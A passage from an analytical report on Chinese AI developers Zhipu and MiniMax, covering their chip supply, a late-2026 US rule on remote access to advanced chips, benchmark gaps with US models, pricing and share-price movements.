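| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | 512 Nvidia H800s | Last stage of training |

GLM-Image is the best evidence that Zhipu can train without Nvidia. Zhipu and Huawei said they trained it entirely on Huawei's servers and software. But it is an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, while GLM-5 has 744 billion. Its success is weak evidence that the same hardware can train much larger models, because problems with memory, links between chips and hardware failures get worse as models grow.

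Zhipu's engineers stored most of GLM-5's parameters in 4 bits each so that the model would fit on a single Huawei server. This is evidence about inference and doesn't show which chips trained the model. Graylin found that leading Chinese models were still trained largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200, accessed through partners abroad.

MiniMax's reports show that it trained on Nvidia chips until at least mid-2025. Nvidia designed one of its chips, the H800, to comply with the first US limits, but Washington blocked further sales of it to China in October 2023. MiniMax's suppliers could keep using the H800s they had but couldn't lawfully import more.

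### Zhipu's reported 1-gigawatt centre

In July 2026 Zhipu seemed to have found a way out of the shortage. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company had built a 1-gigawatt computing centre that used only Chinese chips, and would train and run its GLM models there. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The same people said that Zhipu had bought XCore Sigma, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. XCore Sigma's software helps models run efficiently on chips from different makers, which would be useful to Zhipu because it has seven kinds of chip.

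Later evidence supports a smaller claim. In its half-year results, Zhipu described a cluster of just over 100,000 domestic chips for inference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that in November Zhipu had only partly switched on its data centre.

A gigawatt would power far more than 100,000 chips. Huawei's 384-chip system of 2025 draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. With another 30% for cooling and other equipment, 100,000 such chips would need about 190 megawatts, less than a fifth of the reported capacity. A gigawatt would power around 500,000, which at an illustrative $20,000 each would cost $10 billion, more than five times the money Zhipu had available after its listing. Either someone else is paying for most of the centre, or the gigawatt is the power the site could eventually use. The second explanation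 seems more likely, though both could be true.

Electricity is a poor measure of computing power when the chips differ. A gigawatt is comparable to some of the largest US sites, as OpenAI and its partners planned about 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene, Texas, and Meta about 1 gigawatt for its Prometheus centre in Ohio. But Nvidia's chips do more with the same electricity than Huawei's. Huawei's 384-chip system has a peak of about 300,000 trillion operations per second, while a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips reaches about 180,000 trillion on 145 kilowatts, or about 2.3 times as much per unit of electricity. A gigawatt of these Huawei systems would therefore equal roughly 430 megawatts of Nvidia's.

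Even the smaller cluster is large compared with what past training runs needed. If Zhipu used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, and each delivered 100 trillion useful operations per second, a quarter of what an H200 achieves in practice, it could repeat the training of GLM-4.5 in about 51 days. So Zhipu probably has enough domestic chips to train a model of that size, if it can make them work together reliably. A much larger model would need most of the cluster for months, but paying customers are using the same chips.

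### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country without a US licence. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The data centre kept the chips, and the customer received only the results.

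The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close the overseas rental route on 15 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later, and the public can comment until January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves the old principle in place and instead controls the supply of chips to data centres. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will give "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The bureau will decide applications case by case. A data centre that already has the chips also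 needs a licence if it starts serving such customers on this scale. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for single chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) rounds this to 750, or 330 B200s.

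The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which pool resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unit. A Chinese developer might therefore rent up to the limit at several unconnected sites. This would help little with training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It would suit inference better, since each site can answer different users. But companies that serve customers from several sites usually shift work between them when one gets busy, which could make the sites count as linked. It is also unclear whether BIS will add together the use of all Chinese customers at a site, which would leave less for each.

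The rule also requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. Recipients that are US companies or have a US parent are exempt. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to enforce the rule themselves. An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, will help ByteDance and Alibaba more than Zhipu or MiniMax.

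### What 750 H100s can train

The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model. At 40% of peak speed, a typical rate for a well-run training job, 750 H100s deliver:

- **Each second:** 750 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations
- **In 90 days:** 3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | About 170 days |
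| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | About 270 days |
| GLM-5 enlarged to 3 trillion parameters | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | About 3 years |

*The GLM-5 figure uses 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. The last row keeps the same number of tokens and the same proportion of active parameters.*

A developer could still use 750 H100s for experiments, small models or the later stages of training. MiniMax completed the final stage of training M1 in three weeks on 512 H800s, which count the same as H100s under the threshold. The cluster that trained MiniMax-01 was two to three times the threshold, so it would have needed a licence if it had been abroad.

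Licences remain possible, but BIS reviews applications case by case and has wide discretion. Zhipu's chances look poor, because the US government listed it for helping China's military modernisation and is unlikely to approve the export of thousands of Nvidia chips to it.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed that date, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report published as The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The model has about 3 trillion parameters. One of the two gave separate explanations for the delay so far and for a possible further one:

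| | Release date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | November 2026 | |
| Revised plan | End of 2026 | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| Possible further delay | First quarter of 2027 or later | New US limits on computing abroad |

The chip rule can't explain much of the first delay. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been almost finished, and existing providers still had 90 days to get licences. The further delay is only a forecast by one anonymous person.

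The forecast still implies that Zhipu, or a company that rents computing power to it, was using US chips abroad or planned to, because a US rule on foreign data centres could not otherwise delay GLM-5.5. This fits Graylin's account of how leading Chinese models are trained. The supplier list in Zhipu's prospectus reveals little about where its computing takes place, because a cloud company in Beijing can have servers in Malaysia.

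Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, partly makes up for scarce chips. Constantin reported that Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 115 billion tokens, only 0.5% of the text that Zhipu used to train GLM-4.5. The exchanges are valuable because they show a model how to reason through hard tasks. A developer without them has to generate many attempts with its own model and find the good ones, which takes computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distill, so Chinese developers need more chips just as Washington is limiting what they can rent.

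The US companies created these safeguards themselves, separately from export controls, so the safeguards would have slowed Zhipu even if it could buy any chip it wanted. They also leave gaps, since Moonshot has reportedly switched to distilling models from Google and Meta.

Moonshot seems more exposed to the chip rule than Zhipu, because it trains its models on rented computing abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that if it lost all of that access, the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Moonshot was trying to rent more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Europe offers only limited relief because the threshold applies there too, although European operators can get new chips more easily than operators in the five named countries.

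Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was unfinished. GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu said that a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will hurt Zhipu much less. Zhipu could also get more from the domestic chips it already has, because a smaller model is easier to spread across them.

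### How exposed MiniMax is

MiniMax has not published how much of its computing power is abroad. The share is probably substantial, because the company earns most of its revenue abroad and nearby servers give users faster answers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Beijing cleared MiniMax to keep offering its models overseas under China's own export controls. MiniMax therefore has permission to expand abroad but may struggle to get enough chips there.

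A foreign subsidiary would not solve the problem, because the US rule is based on the ultimate parent company, and MiniMax is headquartered in Shanghai. Alibaba, its main known supplier, is subject to the same rule. *The New York Times* reported that another company, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. If Alibaba loses capacity like this, it will have less to offer MiniMax, even if MiniMax never rented those chips.

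MiniMax could afford to rent far more chips than a foreign data centre may provide without a licence. Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200, rented for about $7.19 an hour in an index that The Business Times quoted in November. Even at that price, 330 B200s would cost only about $10 million for half a year, less than 4% of what MiniMax spent on research in the first half of 2026.

MiniMax also has some advantages over Zhipu. It is not on the Entity List, so its suppliers have a better chance of getting licences. Its models can also be small. Training a model with M2's 10 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 47 days on 750 H100s. Competing with 3-trillion-parameter models within the limit would be much harder.

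MiniMax seems more exposed than Zhipu to the loss of foreign servers for inference, because most of its customers live abroad and Zhipu has a large domestic cluster. Zhipu has fewer alternatives for training. Neither conclusion is certain, because neither company discloses where its computing is located.

### Nvidia sales and affiliates of listed companies

MiniMax could also rent imported Nvidia H200 chips inside China under the January policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If even a tenth of the 400,000 H200s that Beijing approved that month reached cloud companies that serve MiniMax, those companies would have about 50 times the capacity that a foreign data centre may provide without a licence.

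The policy's conditions largely exclude Zhipu from this benefit. Buyers must screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as those restricted under part 744 of the EAR (Federal Register, 2026). Entity List restrictions fall under that part. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s under the policy therefore probably could not rent them to Zhipu, although it could use them for other customers and free some of its domestic chips. Nvidia's total shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of what it ships to US customers.

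BIS suspended the Affiliate Rule until 9 November 2026. Unless it extended the suspension, Entity List restrictions now also cover Zhipu's majority-owned subsidiaries. The November rule already applies to them when they rent large amounts of computing power, because their ultimate parent is in Beijing.

That rule relaxed one part of the EAR by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced. But it tightened another part for Chinese chip designers. Foreign factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for restricted AI use, and BIS removed some of the ways designers from countries such as China could show otherwise. If Zhipu goes ahead with its own AI chip, it will have even less chance of getting a foreign factory to make it.

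### The condition in Zhipu's prospectus

In December 2025 Zhipu's directors expected no material harm from the Entity List in the near future, provided that the United States did not expand the EAR restrictions or list more companies. The first part of that condition no longer holds, because the November rule adds a section to the EAR and restricts a service that Chinese companies could previously buy without a licence.

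The prospectus named dependence on outside computing suppliers as a major risk, and the new rule limits what some of those suppliers can offer. Zhipu could argue that the condition referred only to restrictions on the company itself, since the rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres, but this is a narrow reading. Zhipu could also argue that 11 months is longer than "the near future", but then the directors' forecast would have expired.

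The failed condition doesn't prove material harm. Zhipu can still serve customers on Chinese chips, and the only reported harm from the new rule is a possible delay to GLM-5.5. But investors can no longer rely on the directors' December 2025 assurance, especially when judging whether Zhipu can train models much larger than those it already sells.

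## Whether the gap with US models is widening

Scarce chips hurt Zhipu and MiniMax most if their models fall too far behind to sell. Tang Jie warned in January 2026 that China's gap with the United States might be widening, and test scores from the previous six months supported his warning. By November 2026, Chinese models were probably fewer months behind US models than in January, but further behind in test points.

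### How each measure can mislead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates Chinese models, uses a method from school exams that rates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, then calculates the chance of success from the difference. In its April 2026 evaluation, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

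Press reports often turn such scores into percentages, which can make a gap look tiny. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. China Daily, a state newspaper, called this the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure was lower. Neither percentage means much unless the reader knows the scoring scale. CAISI's 460-point gap is 37% of GPT-5.5's score. If CAISI added 10,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 4% without any change in the models' performance.

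The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind US models on the tests DeepSeek selected, and eight months behind on those CAISI selected. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the result. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it kept some of them private so that developers couldn't train on the answers.

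Easy tests hide differences because every good model gets nearly full marks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows this for the model that Zhipu released in June:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best US model on public release | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (average of three tests) | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91% | 96% | 93% |
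| Fixing faults in real software | 75% | 87% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| Building attacks on a browser engine | 21% | 41% | 57% |

The last column shows the effect of models that developers hold back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. Excluding it makes little difference to most rows but halves Zhipu's deficit in the last row. Outsiders can't test a model that its developer shares with no one, so public comparisons probably understate the US lead.

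Scores from different dates may also come from different tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2025. Its much stronger successor, Kimi K3, scored 57 in July 2026 because the later version of the index was harder.

Measuring the gap in months avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last time the best US score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. A new US record immediately widens the gap in points but not in months, while a strong Chinese release narrows both.

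The gap in points can also be converted into months using the pace of progress. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a 7-point deficit equals about 6 months. Models without a reasoning feature improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same deficit would equal about 14 months. The conversion is reliable only if progress is steady.

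Prices and usage are the measures closest to revenue, but they are weaker evidence of a model's ability. People may choose a model because it is cheap, or because a rival's model isn't available in their country.

### The gap when the companies listed

When Zhipu and MiniMax listed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index with 154.0. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. The 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months at a rate of progress of 14 points a year. Epoch's own method gives almost nine months, because OpenAI's o3 had passed the Chinese score in April 2025. Both results are close to the average delay since 2023, which Epoch put at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

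These scores support Tang's claim. In late July 2025 an earlier Qwen model scored 145.3, about 2 points behind Grok 4, one of the best US models at the time. No Chinese developer clearly beat that score later that year, while the US record rose by more than 6 points. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the gap almost certainly grew.

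Zhipu's best model at the listing was GLM-4.7, and MiniMax's best text models were its M2 series. Epoch's table listed GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M1 but had no score for either company. The nearest comparison for MiniMax is from November 2025, when M2 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Kimi K2 Thinking but ahead of a DeepSeek model that scored 57 (Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025)). CAISI also judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model that month. So MiniMax was near the front among Chinese developers but did not lead them.

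### The gap in late 2026

Chinese developers narrowed the gap quickly in the first half of 2026. CAISI found in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. This put Zhipu six months behind when it released the model in June, compared with eight months for DeepSeek in April. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world at the time.

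Moonshot overtook it a month later with Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) scored the model level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and second only to Claude Fable 5 on office work. GPT-5.5 had been out for only about three months. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027.

US developers then pulled ahead again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on Epoch's index and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score a week later. The US record had therefore risen 20 points in a year, compared with the usual 14.

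Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, describe GPT-5.5 as about 8 points above GPT-5, which puts it at about 158. If Kimi K3 was as good as GPT-5.5, it would also score about 158, which gives a rough estimate of where China stood.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best US score | 154 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
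| Chinese score | 145 (Qwen3-Max) | About 158 (Kimi K3, estimated) |
| Gap in points | 9 | 16 |
| Delay at 14 points a year | 7.5 months | 14 months |
| Time since US models passed the Chinese score | 9 months | About 5 months |

The last two rows disagree because US progress sped up. The first US model clearly better than Kimi K3 was probably Fable 5, released by mid-June. The US record had risen by about 16 points in little more than six months since the spring, so each month of delay meant a gap of about twice as many points as before. Converting the November gap at 14 points a year therefore gives far too long a delay, and five months is the better estimate.

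The Chinese score could be too high or too low. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, while some US models solved close to 90%. That result would pull Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index below 158. But Chinese developers have released newer models since July, including Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. One of them would have to score about 165 to keep the gap at January's 8.7 points. The comparison also comes just after a US record, when the gap in points is at its widest.

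Tang's warning was therefore right if the gap is measured in points, but probably wrong if it is measured in months. China's best score rose by an estimated 13 points, almost as fast as the US record had been rising when Tang spoke, but the US record rose even faster over the same period.

Zhipu's own position improved over the year, especially in cybersecurity. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, about four months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has warned about the dangers of open-weight models. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity, and Epoch researchers used it to break into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.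 They couldn't do the same with Chrome.

MiniMax's position is much less certain. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu but none from MiniMax. MiniMax's revenue growth shows that customers wanted its models, but it doesn't measure how those models compared with the best.

### How much of the gap computing power explains

Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%. New capacity worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year. If both countries grew at that rate, a sevenfold difference would put China about two years behind the United States in the computing power it adds. Chinese models are only five to nine months behind, so Chinese developers must be making up for much of the shortage in other ways. These include smuggling chips and renting them abroad,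 where they aren't counted in China's share. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

Individual models show a similar pattern. Epoch's table includes estimates of the operations used to train each one:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
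| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came out eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and beat it with about an eighth of the computing. Grok 4 used over 100 times as much computing as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 2 points more. Epoch considers its estimate of Grok 4's computing speculative, but even a large error would leave a huge difference. Zhipu and MiniMax trained GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 with about as much computing as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking.

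These figures leave out failed experiments, where Lin Junyang thought Chinese developers were most short of computing power. A developer that follows others can skip many of those experiments because it already knows which methods work.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain why the gap is so uneven. Kimi K3 came first in Code Arena's ranking for building websites, ahead of every US model, but did far worse on the hardest mathematics and on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for its weakness in cyberattacks. A distilled model learns most about the tasks covered by the answers it was trained on, and US developers block many requests for attack code, so there is less of it to copy. This is plausible but hard to prove, because a developer might also have focused on websites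 because customers pay for them.

Zhipu's record suggests that methods also matter a great deal. According to TechNode (2026), post-training alone gave GLM-5.3 a 50% higher score than GLM-5.2 on the company's internal coding test. A company's own test is weak evidence, but the independent findings on cybersecurity support the same conclusion. Post-training still uses computing power, though much less than training a larger model from scratch.

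A lack of talent is a weaker explanation. The Next Web, citing Stanford data, reported that China produces 23% of the world's AI publications and that the movement of AI researchers to the United States has fallen by 89%. China is clearly not short of trained people, although publication counts don't measure the ability to build a leading model.

Yao Shunyu's view that Chinese teams copy quickly but avoid unproven ideas fits the evidence better. Every model to set a record on Epoch's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have followed within months. But a shortage of chips for risky experiments would produce the same pattern.

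Computing power probably does more to explain why Chinese developers don't lead than why they are five months behind rather than ten. It could matter more if AI models start to do much of the research, because developers would then need chips to run those models as well as their experiments. Bogaart and colleagues raise this as a possible cause of faster progress, but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single result.

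### Whether a cheaper, slightly weaker model can sell

Shareholders may not need Zhipu or MiniMax to match the best US model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) argues that as models become more alike, developers compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly warns that by betting on frontier models, the US could lose ground to cheaper, open ones.

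Prices support this argument. In July 2026 a typical task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $1.04 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro (Artificial Analysis (2026)). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable US ones, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

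Both companies' revenue grew rapidly in the first half of 2026. Zhipu's did so even though the company raised its prices, which suggests that low prices were not the only reason customers chose it.

US restrictions sometimes also help Zhipu. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government limited access to Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended the model. Customers outside the United States who had built products on Fable 5 then had a good reason to prefer a model whose weights nobody could withdraw.

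The main reply is that the best-paid work goes to the best model, as Yao suggested with the example of the office worker. How far this holds depends on what a mistake costs. GLM-5.2 cost $0.72 less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. If each failure takes $10 of an engineer's time, that saving disappears when GLM-5.2 fails on about 7 more tasks in every 100.

In CAISI's test of fixing software faults, GLM-5.2 scored about 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5 and 12 below Claude Opus 4.8. On routine programming, its lower price roughly makes up for the extra failures compared with GPT-5.5, but not compared with Claude Opus 4.8. On the harder test of rewriting whole programs, it scored 36 points below GPT-5.5, which would easily be worth its higher price for such work. But if a failure costs only 50 cents, as it might when a model sorts customer messages, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper even if it failed every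 time.

Chinese models' price advantage also shrinks as they improve. Kimi K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol. On office work, it cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* calls Zhipu's model slow and expensive for an open-weight model of its size, at $4.40 per million output tokens compared with a median of $2.10. US developers also sell small, cheap models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

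Low prices are also hard to maintain because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer for each use. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on rented servers, and a cloud company can do the same for Zhipu's customers. Another reason is that the price of any given level of ability is falling very fast, Stewart reports. A model five months behind therefore competes with discounted older US models as well as every Chinese rival at the same level.

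Both companies have moved towards the customers who care most about the gap, Zhipu through its coding subscriptions and MiniMax through its business services. If US models keep pulling ahead on difficult tasks, Zhipu and MiniMax can still grow by handling routine tasks at low prices, but their thin gross margins leave little room to cut prices further.

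## How share prices responded to the risk after January 2026

Both shares rose far above their offer prices in 2026 and then lost most of the gain. In late November Zhipu, which was on the Entity List, still traded at almost three times its offer price. MiniMax was not on the list and traded at about half its offer price. Investors clearly reacted to news about US restrictions and Chinese chips, but so many other things moved the shares that their prices are weak evidence of whether January's buyers had judged the risk correctly.

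MiniMax peaked in March and had its lowest close on 25 November, according to the Securities Times' *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署*. Zhipu peaked three months after MiniMax, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu weighs multibillion-dollar raise after 2,000% surge*. The latest prices here come from TMTPost's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%* for Zhipu and Yi Wan's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026) for MiniMax.

| Zhipu | HK$ | MiniMax | HK$ |
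|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 116.20 | Offer price | 165 |
| 21 January | About 209 | March (highest) | 1,330 |
| Week of 22 June (highest) | 2,980 | Early June | About 839 |
| 24 June | 2,174 | 13 July | 222.80 |
| 13 July | 1,645 | 22 October | Below 165 |
| 21 July | 1,219 | 25 November (lowest close) | 87.40 |
| 24 November | 329.40 | 7 December | 175.20 |

*The early June figure is MiniMax's market value divided by its 314 million shares. The last price in each column comes from during the trading day.*

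### The June order against Anthropic

On Friday 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't guarantee compliance, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, and on Monday its shares rose 33%, according to Bao's *Zhipu shares surge 33% as Wall Street boosts China AI bets*.

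Many investors expected Anthropic's foreign customers to switch. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Next Web that the market "immediately understood the opening". But Bank of America also began covering both companies that Monday and recommended buying them, with price targets of HK$1,250 for Zhipu and HK$500 for MiniMax. GLM-5.2 was also a strong model. In *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, Chang (2026) linked the rise to the model's release and to users leaving US developers because of rising prices.

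MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, so it should have gained at least as much as Zhipu if investors mainly expected foreign customers to need a new supplier. Instead, its shares fell by about three-quarters between early June and 13 July. Much of that fall probably came before the order, since a "buy" rating with a HK$500 target implies that the price was already below HK$500, but any gain from the order didn't last. Zhipu's rise over the following week was therefore probably due more to GLM-5.2 itself than to the loss of a US competitor.

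Analysts also disagreed about how much revenue the order would bring. Jefferies expected Chinese developers to gain little, because most businesses use AI through a provider's interface and don't run open models themselves. This argument applies less to Zhipu than to a company that only gives models away, since Zhipu earned most of its revenue from its own cloud service. Foreign businesses would still have to accept a Chinese provider that was on a US sanctions list.

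By 22 June, Zhipu was worth more than HK$1 trillion (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). JPMorgan expected Zhipu's revenue to grow by more than 534% in 2026, to about RMB4.6 billion. The closing share price on 24 June valued the company at more than 180 times that forecast. Customers displaced by a single US order could justify only a small part of that valuation. Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence expected Zhipu to stay "deeply unprofitable" and to keep needing new money for three years.

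### Losing rivals and losing chips

The June order suggests that US restrictions can raise a Chinese developer's value by removing a US rival from the market, or lower it by reducing the developer's chip supply. The order did not affect Zhipu's chip supply, so only the first effect applied.

That gain depends on having chips, because new customers need computing power. Zhipu's cloud margin was only about 25% in the first half of 2026, so a one-third rise in computing prices could eliminate its gross profit on each new customer. A developer that has to turn subscribers away gains even less from a competitor's absence.

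Zhipu's shares rose 37% on 21 July after reports of its 1-gigawatt data centre using Chinese chips. The rise added about HK$147 billion ($19 billion) to its market value, almost twice the $10 billion that the Chinese chips for such a site might cost. The US did not change any export rules that day, so investors were responding to the prospect that Chinese chips might ease the effects of the existing ones.

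Part of the rise was a rebound. Chang reported that Zhipu's shares had fallen by more than 40% over the previous week, and even after the jump they were 26% below their close on 13 July. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, had also overtaken GLM-5.2, which may explain some of the earlier fall. The data centre later turned out to be only partly in use. But news of a way around the chip shortage should not have moved the price much if investors had been ignoring the shortage. By July, at least, many of them seem to have treated scarce computing power as a real problem.

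### Why the two shares diverged

The biggest difference in July was that holders could sell more shares. The six-month lock-ups ended on 7 July for Zhipu and 8 July for MiniMax (Chan, 2026, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*).

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 446 million | 314 million |
| Shares released from lock-up | 25.7 million | 150 million |
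| Share of the company released | 6% | 48% |

Before the lock-up expired, only about 12 or 13 million shares of each company traded freely. The expiry roughly tripled the number of tradable Zhipu shares and multiplied MiniMax's by about 13. Jiang (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* that MiniMax fell 17% on 13 July, during a broad fall in AI shares, while Zhipu closed almost unchanged.

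The 25.7 million Zhipu shares match the number its cornerstone investors had bought. Zhipu is incorporated in mainland China, where company law generally stops shareholders from before a listing from selling for a year afterwards. Many more of its shares could therefore reach the market in January 2027.

The companies' models were another reason their share prices diverged. MiniMax's shares began to fall quickly after it released M3 on 1 June, and it then went more than four months without a new text model. Zhipu had a popular model in June. The Securities Times attributed MiniMax's long decline to the lock-up expiry, larger losses, stronger competition and pressure on the supply of computing power. MiniMax was also the more expensive of the two companies after its first day of trading, so its shares had more room to fall.

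US controls can't be the main reason MiniMax's shares did so much worse than Zhipu's, because Zhipu faced the stricter restrictions throughout. The controls may still have hurt both companies.

### Raising money for computing

On 9 July, Zhipu set out to raise HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), seven times what it had raised in its listing, by selling new shares. *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reported that Zhipu's share price rose that day. Two days later, Tang Jie told staff in an internal letter that Zhipu would invest in frontier research for two years and "would not pursue short-term monetisation" from applications. Hsiao reported that MiniMax was raising HK$16 billion through shares and convertible bonds for AI infrastructure and model development.

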